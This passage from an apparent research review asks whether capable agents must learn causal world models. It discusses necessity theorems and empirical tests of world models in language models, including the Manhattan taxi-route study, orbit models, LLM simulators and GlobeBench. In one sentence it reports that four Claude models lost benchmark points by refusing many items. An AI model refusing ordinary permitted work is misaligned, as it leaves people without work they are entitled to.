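This theorem doesn't require the agent to return to any state, so it avoids the main obstacle to applying the later theorem to text. But the agent must perform well under a huge range of interventions. An intervention can apply any fixed rule to each variable, as long as the rule ignores the other variables. A yes-or-no variable has four such rules (leave it alone, flip it, set it to yes, or set it to no). Thirty of these variables allow 4^30 combinations, or about 10^18, not counting mixtures of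 interventions. The agent must also perform well when some of its observations are hidden.

The proof uses far fewer interventions than the theorem allows. To find each probability, it fixes the other variables that matter and varies the mixture. If each variable has at most three known causes, there are at most 240 probabilities. An outsider who didn't know the causes of any variable, and tried every setting of the other 29 for each one, would have to examine about 16 billion cases.

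The theorem also excludes decisions that change variables the utility depends on. It covers a system that classifies customers' letters, but not one that replies and so influences what the customers do next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act on their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Richens and Everitt's experiment used 1,000 random environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables.

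### What transition probabilities leave open

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment may know less than an agent that can adapt to changes in it. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that change in the same time step. The table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each combination of values, but it is almost never enough to determine which variable influences the other.

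In the example of the power dips, an observer who checks the factory once a day might see these frequencies:

| | If dips cause faults | If faults cause dips |
|---|---|---|
| Dip and fault | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Dip, no fault | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fault, no dip | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Faults after a battery prevents all dips | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The first four rows are the same, so an agent can be optimal for every goal in the existing factory without knowing the direction. It needs the direction to predict what the battery will do.

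The factored environments described above avoid this problem because each influence takes a full time step, so causes come before effects. This assumption is reasonable if the steps are short. In a conversation where each step is a whole reply, a customer may become annoyed, reject an offer and decide to leave within one step. The transition probabilities then don't show whether she decided to leave because of the offer or rejected it because she had already decided to leave.

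Nayebi points out a further limit. Suppose a machine works half the time whether or not the robot repairs it. Repairs might make no difference on any given day, or every repair might reverse what would have happened without it. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a machine that failed after a repair would have worked without one.

### What separate kinds of tests require

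Nayebi's result on *informational modularity* supports a weaker conclusion than that a good agent must store an environment's separate variables separately. It concerns an agent with limited memory that bets on future events and is evaluated on tests that fall into non-overlapping blocks, such as one about refunds and one about legal threats.

Suppose two conversations end with the same message but require opposite bets on some test. In one the event's probability is at least ½ + γ, and in the other it is at most ½ − γ. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must do badly on at least one of the bets. Let p_i be the share of tests in block i and $\bar\delta$ the agent's average shortfall over the pairs of conversations being compared. The chance that a random pair and a random test from the block produce such a confusion is then at most

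$$\frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.25 and an average shortfall of 1%, the limit is about 3% for a block with 90% of the tests but 30% for a block with the other 10%. If each of 30 machines has its own equally weighted block, the limit is 90% per block. Lowering the limit to 9% requires an average shortfall of about 0.1%.

The agent must therefore remember the distinctions that matter for each block, but it can store them in any form. One number could encode the condition of all 30 machines. The result doesn't show that the agent's model consists of separate parts, or that the agent would apply what it knows to a new combination of values.

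### New objects and relations in language

Text has no obvious set of variables that each have only a few parents. If each token is a variable, the next token can depend on a name that appeared hundreds of tokens earlier. Even three parents have 10^15 possible joint settings when the vocabulary is 100,000 tokens. Facts about the outside system, such as whether an invoice is paid or a file exists, are better candidates for the variables.

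But the list of such facts keeps changing. A new customer brings new orders, requests and relationships to other people, and separate probability tables for every existing customer contain no information about her. According to Richens and Everitt, changes to the set of variables are among those that interventions don't naturally represent, so their theorem gives no guarantee here either.

A *relational model* deals with this by attaching rules to kinds of object rather than to individual objects. If all the machines around the conveyor belt follow the same rule, 16 numbers describe them, whether there are 30 machines or three million. A rule for customers might give the chance that any customer with a faulty product and an unanswered complaint will ask for a refund. The model can apply this rule to a new customer without needing a new table.

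Relational rules also make it easier to repeat an attempt. The mail agent can use a similar customer instead of returning to the same one, so conversations that only grow are no longer an obstacle. The recovery procedure then applies to the shared rule. If probabilities differ by up to ε between customers of the same kind, the error limit increases by ε, as it does for approximate groups of states.

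The outsider still has to know the relevant kinds and relations. A customer can have any number of open requests, so a rule that depends on them needs a summary of them, such as whether at least one is overdue. If any two of 1,000 customers might influence each other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. And a rule for known kinds of payment may not apply to a new kind.

The agent must perform well on combinations it has never encountered, which is called *compositional generalisation*. Suppose it trains on a million random states of the 30-machine factory. It sees less than 0.1% of the possible states, but each setting of a machine's three parents occurs about 125,000 times. An agent that learns the local rules therefore has plenty of data for handling unseen states, but one that memorises whole states does not.

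The evidence that language models learn such rules covers some kinds of new situations but not others. Richens and Everitt describe research on a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed the model's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This suggests that the model could handle new combinations of the board's 64 squares. The research did not test whether it could handle new squares or new kinds of pieces, because Othello never adds either.

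GPT-5.5's results on APIFlow-Bench (2026), which tests long chains of software calls, are more recent and closer to office work. They show that a language model can often carry out many separate steps in sequence, but they don't show that the combinations of steps were new to the model. To test it on new combinations, an evaluator would have to keep certain combinations out of the training data while leaving their parts in, which is difficult without control over the training.

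## What tests of world models in language models have found

Researchers who train their own models can control the training data and choose a world whose rules they know. They have mostly used small models trained on street maps, board games or planetary orbits. Researchers who test large commercial models cannot control what those models have already learned.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

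*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the world as a *finite automaton*, a finite set of states with rules for which moves each state allows and where each move leads. Each move has only one possible result, so there are no probabilities to estimate.

The usual test of such a model checks whether its most likely next move is legal. In some games, a player with no information about the board can pass this test, so passing it is like meeting a theorem's premise that requires nothing. In one such game, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The game has about 10^21 states, one for each combination of column heights. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of them, because few states have a full column.

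Longer continuations reveal more. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata, implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from it. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the model finds the continuations that separate histories leading to different states.

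The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. A state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. Three transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, were trained to continue turn-by-turn directions. One was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on random walks.

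| Test | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (share of separating continuations found) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a random detour per turn | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a random detour per turn | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

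The first row is an average over routes in the test data, so it gives most weight to the states those routes visit. The compression and distinction scores are averages over states drawn uniformly at random, and none of the scores measures the worst case.

Routes in the shortest-route data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include at least one, which is roughly the share that failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most affected routes fail.

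More data of the same kind didn't help. The shortest-route data contain about six tokens per state, the altered-length data about 81 and the random walks about 220. The model trained on altered-length data had 14 times as much data per state as the shortest-route model, and more parameters, but handled detours no better. Nearly shortest routes leave out most wrong turns, however many routes there are. The concentrability coefficient measures this coverage problem.

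Some of the low scores may be due to the probability threshold in the test. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, and a model trained on shortest routes will probably give less than that to some legal turns in the wrong direction. But the threshold doesn't explain the map they reconstructed from routes generated by the random-walk model, the best of the three. That map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

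None of this contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues. "Eventually reach the destination" is a goal of depth 1, where their error bound is trivial. If we count detours as part of the environment, the shortest-route model doesn't meet the theorem's premise either. A driver with the true map always arrives, so when the chance of detours is 10%, the model falls short of that driver by 92% on average, and by at least as much on its worst route.

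Language models were also incoherent in a much smaller world. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models, now several generations old, puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating plans that fit the clues so far, so there are at most 63 states. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two lists of clues had the same implications, it allowed the same further clues only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time.

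### What a model learns from a few new examples

The compression test examines a finished model's outputs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead test how a model generalises when it learns something new. They call this method an *inductive bias probe*.

Suppose a model has learned to continue sequences of moves along a line of five positions. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random. They then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on 100 histories, each with the label of the position where it ends. If the model organises histories by position, it should give the same label to any two new histories that end at the same position. The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and average the results over pairs of histories.

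A transformer scored 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always predicted legal moves. Scores were high with two positions and fell as the number rose to five, so even a tiny state space doesn't guarantee that a model will organise what it learns by state.

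For the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks. The trained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which is reasonable for models trained only to predict moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that changing a model's internal record of the board changes its predictions, because a model can use such a record to choose legal moves without using it for new tasks.

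In the best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion. The state consists of masses, positions and velocities, so there are infinitely many states. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, the formulas that best fitted its predictions were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

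Three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also given ten known force values for each of five solar systems and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the models weren't told that the values were forces.

The orbit model is still accurate by the definition used in the necessity theorems, at least for orbits like those in its training data. A table of what follows each state doesn't have to include a law of gravity. The inductive bias probe has a stronger requirement, because it tests for a compact rule that carries over to other tasks.

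Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the model's representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered the order of these tokens too roughly to calculate distances well.

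In experiments on simple waves with vocabularies of 64 to 1,024 tokens, the shortfall from a perfect ordering was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the vocabulary size and D is the amount of data. Doubling the vocabulary therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good result.

They then used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the activations encoded the force better (about 0.999) and the shape less well. In this simplified world, the last two positions determine the next one, so they serve as the state. Removing the rest of the history led the model towards a rule based on the state, although the longer history gave better predictions.

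Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model used the force when learning a new task, while Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the model's activations. Their reply therefore explains much of the failure but doesn't show that the repaired model would pass the original test. The same repair also doesn't apply directly to text, because nobody knows of a short window of text that always contains the state.

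### Language models as simulators

A language model can also act as the environment. It receives the history and an action, and predicts the environment's response. Tests can use these predictions to measure a world model directly, without recovering one from choices between goals.

*Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) has the design closest to the theorem's table, measuring accuracy over every combination of state and action in small text-based grid worlds. Accuracy did not fall when the grids were made larger, but it did fall when a minimal description of the rules replaced a detailed one. We would expect this if one short rule covers the whole table, whatever the grid's size.

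*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five richer environments. The first three in the table below have bounded sets of states, while the web shop and the software tools are open-ended. The one-step scores are averages over recorded runs, so states visited more often count for more. A prediction is scored as correct only if it matches the real reply exactly. The fine-tuned model is Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

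| Environment | Best score with three examples in the prompt | Score after fine-tuning | Success kept after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text games) | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | Single step only |

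For the last column, Li and colleagues had seven agents work inside the simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The figure is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' usual success rate.

The household result is far better than a trivial bound, although no necessity theorem guarantees it. The amount of data needed also depended on the environment. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs in the bounded environments and about 70,000 in the web shop, but it was still rising at 160,000 examples for the software tools.

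One-step errors reduced success over longer runs less than multiplying them would predict. If every inexact prediction in the web shop ruined the run, only about 9% of ten-step runs would remain usable, yet the agents kept 67% of their usual success. Many of the errors must have concerned details that didn't affect the purchase. Most of the remaining loss came from search results, which the simulator had to invent. When Li and colleagues supplied real results at the start, the share of its usual success that GPT-4o kept rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

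Li and colleagues compare agents that behave differently, though they don't sort transitions by how common they are. They trained the simulators on GPT-4o's runs, and weaker agents often reached situations that were rare in those runs. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 science runs, the weaker GPT-4o-mini kept 49% of its usual success when all the training runs came from GPT-4o, and 81% when they came from four different agents. These percentages are imprecise because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at these tasks, but they fit the results from Manhattan.

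### Changes that the action does not mention

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that in earlier work on text games, even strong prompted models predicted non-trivial transitions with only modest accuracy. They did especially poorly on arithmetic and on changes caused by the environment itself.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them recent, on 1,632 predictions about code, office software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item gives the history and one action, and the correct reply comes from running the action in real software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. All the models got the same 631 items wrong. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, whose own simulator was in the test and came 19th.

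| What the action changes | Average score of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One thing that it names | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | 27.5% |
| Something that it does not name | 5.1% |

The last row may not show that models miss indirect effects, because nearly all of its items are also long, artificial audits. A reply counts as wrong if any value in it is wrong, so a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each value right would pass only 36% of items with 20 values. Scores also fell from 42% to 11% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back. That gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, although few templates had both short and long versions.

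One audit shows that a model can err by applying the right rule for the next step to the wrong current state. The audit depends on a number that the history never displays and that changes 49 times over 720 turns. Grok 4.6 applied the right formulas to 262 instead of the true value, 89. *EnvSimBench* (2026) separates applying the rule from tracking the state by giving the model the current state and the logic of the action. The theorem of Richens and colleagues separates them by assuming that the agent always observes the state.

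The GlobeBench scores are averages over items that the researchers designed, so they don't measure worst-case performance or weight states by how often an agent visits them. They also cover only single steps, and four Claude models lost points because they refused many items. A low score doesn't show that a theorem's premise is unmet, because an agent can often achieve its goal without predicting the whole reply. For example, a mail agent may need to know whether a refund will go through, but not what every field in the database will contain afterwards.

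### Looking inside compared with watching choices

Researchers often look for a world model by *probing*. They record a network's internal activations and train a small program, usually a linear one, to read some property of the world from them. In the Manhattan experiment, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time for the shortest-route model, which scored 0.10 for compression.

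A probe needs a label for each property it is trained to detect. Labeling was feasible for 4,580 intersections, and it is feasible for the 64 squares of an Othello board if each square has its own probe. Nobody could label 10^1004 contexts individually. Probing a model of text therefore requires the same kind of simplification as the theorems, such as grouping states or treating variables separately.

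The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues needs no access to activations, but it also requires someone to specify the states. The agent must be able to return to those states and be competent at the either-or goals.

Linear probes and recovery from choices can miss different things. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and it can find information that the network never uses. Vafa and colleagues add that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, in which case a probe can't show which one the model uses. Probes for the current state also don't show how likely each next state is. Recovery from choices measures those probabilities, but it misses any information the agent has but doesn't act on.

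Vafa and colleagues' map reconstruction also works from behaviour, but it uses ordinary routes instead of choices between goals, and moving through the streets involves no chance.

### Applying the recovery procedure to a language model

Richens and colleagues tried their procedure on agents with a built-in model in a 20-state environment. A similar test of a language model could use a simulated booking system in which each of 20 actions succeeds with a probability the evaluator sets. The language model would first have to learn these probabilities, for example through fine-tuning on logs, because the test would mostly measure arithmetic if the prompt contained them.

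The evaluator could then present the usual either-or goals in plain English, such as at most three successes in ten bookings or more than three, with buttons A and B as the two possible first actions. Swapping A and B would reveal any preference for one button. Testing 20 actions would take 8,000 prompts, with ten thresholds, both button orders and 20 repetitions to allow for random choices.

Two further checks would help interpret the answers. In a separate set of prompts, the evaluator could give the model the true probability that an action succeeds. If the model still chose badly, the problem would be its planning, not its estimate. The evaluator could also ask the model directly for this probability and compare its reply with the estimate inferred from its choices.

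The premise needs a separate test. The evaluator knows every probability, so they can easily calculate how much each wrong first choice lowers the chance of success. But the failure rate also includes mistakes in carrying out the ten bookings, so the model would have to complete them too. The simulator must allow each booking to start from the same state.

To test whether size matters, the evaluator could build two larger versions of the booking system, one with thousands of added customers who follow the existing rules and one with thousands who have unrelated rules of their own. If the counting argument is right, a model of fixed size should eventually fail in the second version but could still succeed in the first. The evaluator could also make some outcomes rare in the logs to see whether the model's estimates get worse for transitions it has seldom seen.
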